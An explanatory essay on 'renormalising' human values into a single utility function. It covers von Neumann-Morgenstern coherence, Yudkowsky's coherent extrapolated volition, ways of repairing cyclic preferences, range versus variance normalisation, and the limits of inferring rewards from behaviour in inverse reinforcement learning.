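# The many ways to renormalise human values, and why choosing one is hard

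## What does it mean to renormalise human values?

Renormalising a person's values means repairing and idealising them to produce one consistent scale that assigns a number to every possible outcome. The subject belongs partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what values are and what could make claims about them true, and partly to decision theory, the formal study of choice. It comes up whenever someone proposes to act on what a person really wants, or on what humanity would want after more thought. People's current wants are a poor guide because they conflict, leave questions open and change. A repaired version might be a better guide, but there are vastly many ways to make the repairs, they give different results, and philosophers disagree about how to choose among them.

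Suppose Ruth is choosing between three flats, one by the canal, one over a bakery and one near the station. She compares them on rent, light and commute. On rent, the order from best to worst is canal, bakery, station. On light it is bakery, station, canal, and on commute it is station, canal, bakery. Between any two flats, she prefers the one that is better on two of the three criteria. So she prefers the canal to the bakery, the bakery to the station, and the station to the canal. Each preference is sensible enough by itself, but together they form a cycle.

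Ruth also has a gap in her values. She has no view on whether a world of a few million people who live for a thousand years would be better than a world of ten billion who live for eighty. She isn't indifferent between the two, because if she were, one extra happy day for everybody in either world would make her prefer that world, and it doesn't. Finally, she wants her brother's restaurant to fail. She knows that she envies him, and she wishes she didn't have this desire.

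### What a utility function is, and why Ruth has none

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. A gamble's expected number is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If Ruth's utility function assigned 0 to the station flat, 6 to the bakery flat and 10 to the canal flat, she would rather have the bakery flat for certain than a coin toss between the other two, which has an expected number of 5. She would prefer the gamble if the chance of the canal flat rose above 60 per cent.

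The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences over gambles fit such a function exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B, so that nothing is infinitely better than anything else.
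- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with A among its prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Preferences are coherent if they meet these conditions, and Ruth's do not. Her preferences among the three flats go in a circle, which violates transitivity, so the flats can't be scored in a way that always gives the one she prefers a higher number. A landlord who held all three leases could charge her a small fee for each swap to a flat she likes better, and after three swaps she would be back where she started with less money. Her inability to compare the two worlds violates completeness.

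She is not unusual. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) state that individual humans have incoherent preferences, and their evidence includes the work of the French economist Maurice Allais. In Allais's problem, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice differs from the first only in that an 89 per cent chance of a million, which both options shared, is replaced by an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Under independence, that change should not affect which option people prefer.

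Ruth's envy is a different kind of problem, because the four conditions don't rule it out. Someone can want a thing, wish she didn't, and still rank every outcome without a cycle or a gap. But anyone who writes down Ruth's numbers has to decide whether the desire counts or gives way to her meta-preference, which is her preference about what to prefer.

Even for a coherent person, a utility function fixes only the ratios of the intervals between outcomes, not the numbers themselves. In the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2008) blog post *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, a commenter named Krishnaswami argued that "twice as bad" has no clear meaning, because one can stretch a utility function, for instance by raising 2 to the power of each number, without changing the order of outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that gambles show the difference. Ruth's 0, 6 and 10 for the station, bakery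 and canal flats would become 1, 64 and 1,024, and she would now prefer the coin toss, at 512.5, to the bakery flat. If one instead doubles every number and adds 3, the flats have 3, 15 and 23, the toss comes to 13, and she chooses the bakery flat as before. In both the original and the doubled version, the bakery flat lies six tenths of the way from the station flat to the canal flat. Whoever repairs Ruth's preferences must therefore settle the relative distances between outcomes as well as their order.

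### The definition and the word

A renormalisation is a map from a person to a single utility function. Its input is everything about her that might bear on her values: her evaluative attitudes (any desire, judgement, commitment or care that counts for or against something), her behaviour, and the ways she reflects and changes her mind. If *D* stands for all those facts about Ruth and *R* for the map, then *R*(*D*) = *u*, where *u* is a utility function that gives a number to every outcome. "Renormalisation" can also refer to *u* itself.

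Part of renormalisation is repairing the values Ruth already has. One procedure might delete the weakest of her three preferences about flats, and another might score each flat on rent, light and commute according to how much she cares about each, then add up the scores. The rest is idealisation, which means working out what she would value under improved conditions, such as more information or longer reflection. For example, she might stop envying her brother if she saw his accounts, or form a view about the two worlds after ten years of philosophy.

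In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), a theorist of artificial intelligence, applied the word more to the procedure than to the values. He wanted a process for working out what people would wish that could also "renormalize, rewrite itself, or replace itself entirely" if people would wish that. Four years later he applied the word to the values themselves and called morality "a project of renormalizing intuition". He wrote that people have intuitions about what is desirable, and further intuitions about how to settle conflicts between intuitions and how to build general principles out of particular cases. Someone who kept the first kind but refused to build on the second would go in circles, much as Ruth does with her flats. One reader took renormalising to mean making the intuitions consistent and proportional to each other, and objected that even perfectly consistent intuitions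 can bear no relation to reality.

The same 2008 thread contains an early use that is closer to the present one. A commenter, Richard Hollerith, had complained that Yudkowsky meant to put humanism at the centre of the future. Another commenter, probably Mitchell Porter, replied that it would perhaps be "renormalized" humanism, whose outcome need not centre on human beings at all. He argued that this was possible because Hollerith, a human, had himself arrived at values that were not human-centred. But the process had to start from human preferences, because someone who threw them all out at the beginning would have no reason left not to fill the world with paperclips. The commenter wrote of starting from "a human utility function", as if people already had one. Someone who later responded to this point addressed Porter by name, which suggests he wrote the comment, but also credited him with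 bringing up Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which the comment does not mention.

### Finding values and making them

Whether people already have a utility function matters a good deal for what a renormalisation does. Imagine a robot whose programmers have written its utility function, "maximise paperclips", into a slot in its software. The robot's behaviour is evidence of its values, but an engineer could also learn them by reading the slot. She could give the robot more memory and better information, then check that the slot still held the same goal. For such a robot, there is a clear difference between an improvement that preserves its values and one that replaces them.

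Humans do not seem to have such a slot. Yudkowsky remarked in 2004 that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so choosing this formalism already introduces some mismatch with how people decide. A person has a tangle of beliefs, habits, loves and rules of thumb, none of them labelled as the real goal. A renormalisation turns this tangle into something that can do the job of the robot's slot, but there is no original goal to compare the result with.

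A renormalisation procedure defines a person's values, rather than discovering them, only if there is no independent truth about value. If some outcomes were better than others regardless of how anybody felt about them, we could judge the procedure by its accuracy, as we judge a clock by whether it matches the actual time. Many people who are drawn to idealisation reject this picture. They hold that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. On that view, the procedure has no independent truth to match, so any fault in it must be something other than inaccuracy.

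The contrast is less sharp in easy cases. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. We don't need a theory to conclude that Fred wants box B, because correcting his belief about where the diamond is doesn't change his desire for it. Ruth's circle of flats is different because she isn't mistaken about any fact about the flats.

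### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for renormalising human values is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Yudkowsky put forward as the first goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more as they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act on the result only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges, where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". Knowing more covers cases like Fred's. Thinking faster covers cases where someone would have found a better plan with another week to think. CEV includes growing up together because people form their values among other people, and it would be strange to treat the conclusions a person would reach in isolation as her wishes.

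Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is the degree to which no single answer can be predicted. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in Ruth's circle, or in someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today. Agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their wishes are as well as on how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a faint, muddled wish of 60 per cent. If the extrapolation turned out too chaotic, the AI was to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

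CEV fits the definition of a renormalisation only loosely. It starts from all of humankind, and it can leave questions open where a utility function must assign a number. "Coherent" in its name refers to agreement among people's extrapolated wishes rather than the coherence of one person's preferences. Yudkowsky also meant CEV as a starting point, and its first task was to find out which procedure people would want in its place.

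### The argument

The case for thinking that the choice of a renormalisation is a serious problem has five premises:

1. Human beings have no ready-made utility function.
2. Many procedures would supply one.
3. The functions that these procedures supply differ.
4. Some of those functions would be bad to maximise.
5. Choosing among the procedures takes a criterion, and any such criterion is itself evaluative.

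If all five are true, nobody can calculate a person's one correct utility function from the facts about her alone. Somebody also has to make a value judgement, and that judgement may be bad.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, though some people have doubted it. In the 2008 thread, a commenter called Frank argued that every brain must contain a mechanism that decides which of the options under consideration wins, and that this amounts to a personal ordering. Another commenter, Eisegetes, answered that most people stop at "this action is not wrong" and rank no further, and that a brain has far too few states to hold a separate rank for every possible action. Ruth's case seems to favour Eisegetes, because she can pick a winner every time she compares two flats, yet her choices do not form an ordering.

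Premise 2 is almost trivially true if any procedure counts. Yudkowsky points out that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition. The argument needs the stronger claim that there are many procedures a thoughtful person could defend.

A thought experiment from Muehlhauser and Helm seems to support premise 4. They imagine a genie that will enforce any consistent moral theory literally and for ever. Told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of one tiny, blissful mind, so a consistent theory can clearly lead to a bad outcome. But the premise needs a standard for calling the outcome bad. If a renormalisation constitutes Ruth's values, it is odd to add that its result might be bad for her to pursue. A defender of the premise who also rejects independent truths about value must be judging the result by some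 other standard, most likely the unrepaired attitudes that people have now.

The most disputed premises are 3 and 5. The objection to premise 3 is the hope that sensible procedures would lead to the same values, or nearly the same, if they ran for long enough. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions might settle into different self-consistent end points or might all reach essentially the same one. He was not much troubled by the first possibility, as long as the end point was a nice place to live. The question matters more to anyone who is troubled by it, because there would be no choice to make if the defensible procedures all agreed.

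The dispute over premise 5 is about whether some criteria are neutral. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky comes close to saying that they are. He reads the Allais choices as the brain's failure to multiply, and points out that people who handle uncertainty in any other way risk losses. One of his readers replied that Yudkowsky had two intuitions, a liking for what feels good and a liking for mathematical proportion, and that in saying "shut up and multiply" he was reporting which was stronger. The reader has a point. If Ruth minds losing money, the threat of loss gives her a reason to break her circle, but not to break it at one place rather than another. Someone who takes the certain million in Allais's problem may be making an error, or may care about certainty for its own sake. Calling the choice an error requires a normative assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake,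 and no record of the person's choices contains that assumption.

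## How many utility functions fit one set of inconsistent preferences?

Even a cycle of just three preferences has several repairs. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a traveller who would rather go on holiday to New York than to San Francisco, to San Francisco than to Los Angeles, and to Los Angeles than to New York. She pays to swap one ticket for another and, like Ruth with her flats, can end up where she started with less money. Suppose someone wants to break her cycle and change as little as possible. Reversing any one of the three preferences is enough:

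| Preference reversed | Order that results | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | New York |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | San Francisco |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco | Los Angeles |

Each of the three repairs keeps two of her three preferences and puts a different city first, so all three satisfy the rule "change as little as possible" equally well. Carlsmith supposes that she would settle on New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles if she thought about the money she was losing. That may be true of her, but it depends on how she reflects, and someone else with the same three preferences could settle on a different order.

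It also isn't obvious what counts as a small change. Instead of reversing a preference, one could replace it with indifference. Replacing one preference doesn't break the cycle, but replacing all three does, because the traveller is then indifferent between all the cities. If each replacement counts as less than a third of a reversal, this is the smallest repair.

Another way to repair inconsistent preferences is to keep them all and describe the options more finely. The blog post *Consistencies as meta-preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Travelling round this cycle makes sense if she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose, though without those details it would seem a waste of her life. San Francisco on a Tuesday and San Francisco on a Sunday are different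 outcomes, and a utility function can give them different numbers. It is hard to decide how fine the descriptions should be, because if every difference in circumstances makes a new outcome, nobody's choices can ever form a cycle that needs repair.

Even if we know how strongly the traveller holds each preference, two sensible ways of using those strengths can pick different cities. Suppose she prefers New York to San Francisco with a strength of 4, San Francisco to Los Angeles with a strength of 9, and Los Angeles to New York with a strength of 3. If we drop the weakest preference, New York wins. But we could also look for the scores whose differences come closest to all three strengths, using least squares, the standard measure of fit. Going round the circle, her strengths add up to 16, whereas the differences between any consistent scores must add up to zero. The best fit therefore subtracts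 a third of 16, or about 5.33, from each strength. This puts San Francisco 1.33 ahead of New York and 3.67 ahead of Los Angeles, so San Francisco wins.

### How quickly the repairs multiply

If the traveller has twenty cycles like this one, on unrelated subjects, she can repair each of them independently in three ways. That gives her 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, equally small ways to repair them all.

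Gaps in a person's preferences increase the number of utility functions that fit them. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to order ten options that a person hasn't ranked, and 102,247,563 if we allow ties. Even without ties, it would take at least 22 yes-or-no answers to single out one order, because no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. That would be manageable for someone who already had a ranking, but someone with no view, like Ruth with her two worlds, would be forming her answers during the interview.

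It is doubtful whether real people have twenty cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalysed data from a famous 1969 study of intransitive preferences by the psychologist Amos Tversky and from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking, partly because of problems in how researchers have tested for them. But there is a theoretical reason to expect some cycles. As *Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence* (2009) recounts, Kenneth May showed in 1954 that, under certain further assumptions, a person who responds to several values at once will have intransitive preferences. Ruth's preferences become intransitive in this way because she goes with the majority of her three criteria.

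Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, argues that transitivity can fail even when a person's values never change, if those values have several dimensions that combine in some way other than addition. Adding up Ruth's scores for rent, light and commute would rule out a cycle, but she would have to decide how much rent a sunny kitchen is worth. So the problem remains even if cycles are rare, because a person with no cycles still has to weigh the things she cares about against each other.

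In a 2009 forum discussion, one participant described a person's preferences as a graph, with an arrow from one situation to another for each preference. Some arrows are missing and some form loops. Any method of turning this graph into a complete ordering has to alter it somewhere, and different methods destroy different parts of what the person actually prefers. The participant doubted that there was a single canonical method. Another participant objected that the loops might be noise in the person's answers and not part of her preferences. When we ask what she prefers, we want the correct answer, which may differ from the one she gives. The first replied that we would still need at least a conceptual way to distinguish the noise from the preferences. That seems right in the traveller's case. One of her three preferences may well be a mistake, but we need some reason to say which.

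### Putting two values on one scale

Choosing an order doesn't settle the relative distances between the options' utilities, as we saw with Ruth's flats. Suppose we rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third, and give New York a utility of 1 and Los Angeles 0. San Francisco can then have any utility in between, so each of the three repairs allows a continuum of utility functions. With ten options in a fixed order, we would have eight such numbers to choose.

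A natural way to construct a utility function is to score each outcome on each thing a person cares about and add up the scores. But the scores come in arbitrary units, so one can swamp the rest. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, imagines someone who mostly believes that average happiness is what matters, gives some credence to total happiness, and gives a tiny credence to a strange theory that multiplies average happiness by 2 to the power of the population. If she can create one person, a thousand or ten thousand, the strange theory determines her choice because its numbers are so large. To prevent this, we have to normalise the utility functions, which means putting them on a common scale before adding them.

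Suppose the traveller gives up on cities and compares four holidays by how much solitude they offer, *u*, and how much time with her family, *v*:

| Holiday | Solitude, *u* | Family, *v* |
|---|---|---|
| W: a mountain hut | 1 | 0 |
| X: her parents' farm | 0.05 | 1 |
| Y: her sister's flat | 0 | 1 |
| Z: a coach tour with strangers | 0 | 0 |

She says she cares about the two equally. Under range normalisation, this means that the gap between the best and worst options should be the same size for both values. The method divides each value by its gap, which is already 1 for both. The hut scores 1 and the farm scores 1.05, so she goes to the farm.

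Variance normalisation instead equalises how widely the scores spread around their average. It divides each value's scores by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The standard deviation is 0.5 for family and about 0.43 for solitude, which is lower because three of the four holidays offer little or no solitude. Dividing by a smaller number makes solitude count for more. The hut now scores about 2.35 and the farm about 2.12, so she goes to the hut.

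Both methods give the two values equal weight, but they disagree about what has to be equal. There are other candidates too. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, discuss six methods, which give these results for the four holidays:

| What the method makes equal | Divisor for *u* | Divisor for *v* | Hut (W) | Farm (X) | Winner |
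|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from best to worst (range) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | Farm |
| Gap from best to mean | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 2.07 | Farm |
| Gap from mean to worst | 0.26 | 0.50 | 3.81 | 2.19 | Hut |
| Standard deviation (variance) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 2.35 | 2.12 | Hut |
| Average distance from the median | 0.26 | 0.50 | 3.81 | 2.19 | Hut |
| Average difference between two options | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 1.60 | Hut |

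### The case for variance and the case for range

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively favour variance. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. In a footnote they suggest, more speculatively, that the same methods could weigh goods that seem incommensurable, such as people's wellbeing and the environment. The traveller's solitude and family time are a small example of such goods.

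Their guiding idea is "equal say", the principle that theories in which a person has equal credence should have equal influence over her decisions. They reject the two methods that measure from the mean to one end of the scale, because these give a theory a different weight from its mirror image, in which every gain is an equal loss. They object to range normalisation with the case of Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The best outcome for her utilitarianism is ten billion happy lives, and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Absolutism sorts almost everything into two classes, permitted and forbidden, so a single lie spans its whole range. Range normalisation therefore makes the lie as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives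 of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie would then have to tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent.

They also give a geometrical argument. If there are only two options, we can draw a utility function as a point on a plane, using the numbers it gives the options as coordinates. Functions on the diagonal give both options the same number, so they have no influence on the choice. The further a function lies from the diagonal, the more influence it has. Giving two functions equal influence therefore means putting them at equal distances from the diagonal. For ordinary straight-line distance, this is equivalent to giving them equal standard deviations. The argument works for any finite number of options.

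Other measures of distance support other methods, however. If the distance between two functions is the largest difference between them on any one option, the same argument supports range. If it is the sum of their differences over all the options, the argument supports the average distance from the median. Infinitely many other measures are possible, and the three philosophers accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one. So they add a second argument, based on voting power. Variance is the only method that ensures a slight rise in a person's credence in a theory produces the same gain, by that theory's own standards, whichever theory it is. If one counts only how often the extra credence changes the decision, and ignores how much is at stake, this argument instead supports the average difference between two options. Variance is the only method that both arguments can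 support. This is a fairly modest reason to favour it, since each argument supports it only on one way of making "equal say" precise.

Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three people but reached a different view. He writes that in a certain sense the work failed, because no method proved better than the others in every way. To his surprise, range normalisation, which he calls the "dumbest" of the methods, had the best formal properties. One of its advantages is that it ignores duplicates. Suppose the traveller finds a second mountain hut exactly like the first. The best and worst scores stay the same, so range normalisation still favours the farm. But the standard deviation of solitude rises to 0.48 and that of family falls to 0.49. Each hut now scores 2.07 and the farm 2.14, so the duplicate makes variance normalisation switch from the hut to the farm.

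Range normalisation also ignores irrelevant differences between possible worlds. Suppose a person will learn, before she acts, whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected, and none of her values concerns stars. It shouldn't matter whether we treat this as one possible situation or two, and under range normalisation it doesn't. It does matter under variance normalisation, which is based on the spread of results over all the plans she could follow, because a plan's good results under one colour partly cancel its bad results under the other. Armstrong considers this a serious worry, since the world is full of such details.

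A defender of variance can answer the point about duplicates. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord say that their method needs a measure over the options, a rule for how much each one counts. If the two huts together count as much as one did before, the traveller goes back to the hut. They propose taking the measure from the decision-maker's prior probabilities, the ones she has before seeing any evidence. But then the repair of her values depends on another feature of her mind, which is hard to find out. They also prove that any of these methods, if applied afresh to each decision, can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A, so looking only at the options in front of her could bring back the traveller's original problem.

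Range has a weakness too, because one extreme option can change which holiday wins. Suppose there is a fifth holiday on which the traveller quarrels with her whole family, and it scores 0 for solitude and −1 for family. She would never choose it, but it doubles the range of family, so the farm's total drops to 0.55 and the hut wins with 1. Armstrong says it isn't clear why the worst possible outcome should matter. He finds the gap from best to mean the most appealing method, because the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best.

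Some proposals take the scale from outside the list of options. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving one extra dollar the same value on every scale, so that remote possibilities wouldn't decide people's everyday behaviour, but then found a flaw. If a value has diminishing returns, an extra dollar does more for it when little is being spent on it. Keeping the dollar's value fixed then means lowering that value's weight, so even less is spent on it, and eventually nothing. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, propose a different unit for comparing people, the smallest difference a person can notice. If we used it within one person, and the traveller could tell apart twenty degrees of solitude but only five of family time, the hut would beat the farm by 20 to 6. But it is hard to see why her ability to notice differences should settle what matters to her.

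### Scaling by what a person could achieve

Everyone agrees on the best and worst of the four holidays, but when values concern the whole world, the best outcome depends on who is trying to bring it about. This came up in the comments on another of Armstrong's posts, *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019), in which he combines one person's conflicting leanings about population ethics into a single function. He scales each leaning by its range. The top of the range is the result he would expect if the person did everything possible to promote that value, and the bottom is the result if she did everything possible to frustrate it.

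A commenter asked whether this meant everything a human could realistically do or everything an unlimited optimiser could do. Armstrong first answered that either would work. The commenter pointed out that the results are very different. If one of the values is the total amount of pleasure, an unlimited optimiser could take over the universe and turn all of it into pleasure, while one human might get an eight-billionth share to work with, so the range is 8 billion times larger for the optimiser. For a value with strongly diminishing returns, the range might be only 2 or 100 times larger. Since the method divides by the range, switching standards changes the relative weight of the two values by a factor of between 80 million and 4 billion.

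Armstrong withdrew his answer and said that the right standard was what the person herself could do. The commenter objected that two people who were identical except for their abilities would then end up with different values, which is odd if the aim is to find out what each of them wants. Armstrong replied that the range is meant to measure how much difference it makes to a value whether the person works for or against it. If she is about to program a powerful AI, that difference is enormous, and he thinks the range should include it. This explains what he is measuring, but the result is still odd, because a woman's values would be repaired differently after she got a job at an AI laboratory.

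The date also matters in other ways. Armstrong imagines a value that a person can set to 0 or 1 within the next day, but can change by at most a ten-billionth after that. If we normalise today, its range is 1. If we wait two days, its range is minute, and dividing by it gives the value billions of times more weight. He concludes that one must normalise only once, at a particular time. The commenter thought that people would almost certainly regret doing so, which suggested to him or her that the idea was flawed. Armstrong thought that any method based on differences in expected future value has the same feature, and that choosing an idealised moment in the past would still be choosing a moment. He mentioned the alternative of turning each value into concrete examples and seeing how strongly people approve or disapprove of them. But this would carry over a familiar fault in people's reactions,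 which hardly grow when the number of people affected goes from a thousand to a million.

### Do the differences matter?

To a large extent, these functions are the same for practical purposes. If the traveller's twenty cycles are all about holidays and ice cream, her 3.5 billion repairs differ only on unimportant matters. They can all rank a week in any of the three cities above a week in hospital. Carlsmith similarly doubts that many idealised versions of himself would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, even if they disagree about a lot.

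The worked case gives the reply some support too. Measured from the worst holiday, the hut falls only about 5 per cent short of the farm under range normalisation, and the farm falls about 10 per cent short of the hut under variance normalisation. These gaps are small because, as the weights shift gradually from one value to the other, the choice changes only where two options tie. Two functions with similar weights will therefore each score the other's choice almost as highly as their own. But the small difference in score hides a large difference in what happens to her, since one holiday is a week almost alone and the other is a week with her parents.

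But the number of repairs is a poor guide to how much they differ, since many repairs can be nearly alike and a few can be very different. The gap in Ruth's preferences between the two worlds has only three repairs, because she can prefer either world or be indifferent. Her choice among them could decide whether she works towards a future with a few million people or one with ten billion.

The weights needn't be similar either. Suppose that, for the commenter's two values, the most pleasure an unlimited optimiser could produce is 8 billion units on the human scale, while the value with diminishing returns runs from 0 to 2. Suppose also that the optimiser must give up half the pleasure to raise the second value from its worst to its best. On the human scale, keeping all the pleasure scores 8 billion and the compromise scores just over 4 billion. On the unlimited scale, where each value runs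 from 0 to 1, keeping all the pleasure scores 1 and the compromise scores 1.5. Choosing the compromise therefore loses almost half the best score on the human scale, and keeping all the pleasure loses a third of the best score on the unlimited scale. The two functions would still favour different options if the compromise required giving up only a millionth of the pleasure, because on the human scale that would mean losing 8,000 units to gain 2.

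## Can a person's behaviour show which utility function is hers?

The repairs so far start from a list of a person's preferences. Perhaps we could avoid choosing among these repairs by watching her for long enough. If the traveller always ends up in New York and never complains, perhaps she preferred New York all along. Economists call this idea revealed preference. They assume that people choose what they prefer, and infer their preferences from their choices. The counterpart in artificial intelligence is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers the reward function behind them. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the utility of a course of action is the sum of its rewards over time.

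Even if a person is perfectly rational, her behaviour doesn't fully determine her reward function. Suppose we change Ruth's reward function by adding 5 points for any action that takes her into the kitchen and subtracting 5 points from whatever she does next. If she cares as much about the next moment as about this one, the two changes cancel out and she has no reason to behave differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves, for a standard model of a nearly optimal agent, that behaviour in one environment determines the reward function except for adjustments of this kind.

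With ten situations and three possible actions in each, there are thirty rewards to find. We can observe at most how often Ruth takes each action, and because the frequencies in each situation add up to 1, they give us only twenty independent numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies the missing ten by adding one restriction for each situation. It also describes the reverse strategy, which uses a player's choices to work out what she believes when we already know what she wants, for example because she gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it.

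Changing the environment reduces the ambiguity. Suppose a builder moves the kitchen, so that turning left now leads to the bathroom. The bonus is still attached to turning left, so Ruth's behaviour will show that she never cared about turning left. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also changes the environment, but aims to recover only the part of the reward that matters for strategy, because complete rewards are in general impossible to recover even from infinite data. Neither changing the environment nor recovering less of the reward helps with a person who makes mistakes, unless we already know what kind.

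### Planners and rewards

Suppose Ruth eats a slice of cake, then says she shouldn't have. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong describe cases like hers in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) by separating what a person wants from how she acts on it. A policy, π, specifies what someone would do in every situation. A planner, *p*, is a rule that turns any reward function *R* into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the policy Ruth follows, the pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour when *p*(*R*) = π.

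In this setup, the observer knows Ruth's whole policy, π, including what Ruth would do in situations that never arise, and she knows how the world responds to each action. She can already predict everything Ruth will do, so further observation would teach her nothing. She only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

With the cake in front of her, Ruth eats it, and afterwards she voices regret. At least four pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

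| Planner | Reward for eating / leaving the cake | Reward for voicing regret / staying silent | What Ruth wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | To eat cake and complain about it |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | To do neither |
| Indifferent: eats and voices regret whatever the rewards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Nothing |
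| Impulsive: takes the lowest reward when sweets are within reach, and the highest otherwise | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | To leave the cake, and to be honest if she fails |

Most people would say that the impulsive pair describes Ruth best. A helper who agreed would keep cake out of her reach, whereas one who accepted the rational pair would offer her another slice. Watching Ruth at more parties would not show which helper is right, because all four pairs predict the same behaviour at every party.

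The cake example generalises. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. Their proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Ruth's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a method of inference can't work without assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong connect theirs with David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. We can't calculate how probable Ruth's behaviour is under a given reward function without first assuming how probable each planner is.

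Hedging doesn't help much either. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever a helper does, under some reward function she falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose the helper must either give Ruth the cake or take it away, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The wrong choice falls 2 short of the best result. Tossing a coin gives an expected result of 0, which is still 1 short.

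### Is the intended explanation the simplest?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations of the same data, a rule known as Occam's razor. The rule concerns evidence, and whether simplicity also counts in favour of a moral theory is a separate question. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out three of Ruth's four pairs, even though they look contrived. They call these three pairs degenerate, in contrast to the intended pair, which matches our considered judgement of Ruth's biases.

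Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. Suppose the simplest of all the pairs compatible with Ruth's behaviour takes a program of a billion bits. One more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns this into a program for her policy π. A few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate pairs:

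- For the indifferent pair, write a planner that ignores its input and outputs π, and add a reward function that is always 0.
- For the rational pair, write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action π specifies and 0 to every other action, and add a planner that takes the action with the highest reward.
- For the anti-rational pair, put a minus sign in front of both parts of the rational pair.

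If the extra lines come to a thousand bits, each degenerate pair takes at most a billion and one thousand bits, so all three are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with Ruth's behaviour, so is (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. The intended pair therefore also has a negated version that is compatible and almost as simple, but has exactly the opposite values.

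The proof depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the intended pair, while every other pair could take an enormous amount of text to write out. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as adding a minus sign or searching for the highest reward are short. "Reasonable" has no settled definition, but this isn't a serious weakness, because these steps are short in ordinary programming languages.

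Other measures of complexity don't help much. Penalising slow pairs needn't exclude the rational pair. Its planner would seem to have to run π once for every possible action to find the highest reward, but according to the paper's first appendix, a planner that can read the reward function's code could recognise π inside it and run it only once. The indifferent pair isn't slow. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs but admits mixtures of them, such as a Ruth who is indifferent on weekdays and rational at weekends.

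However, the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, not that the intended pair is any further from it. Small differences can matter, because the usual way of turning complexity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. If the intended pair were twenty bits simpler than a rival, it would be about a million times more probable. To show that a preference for simplicity would mislead us, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the intended pair to be well above the minimum, which they offer as a conjecture.

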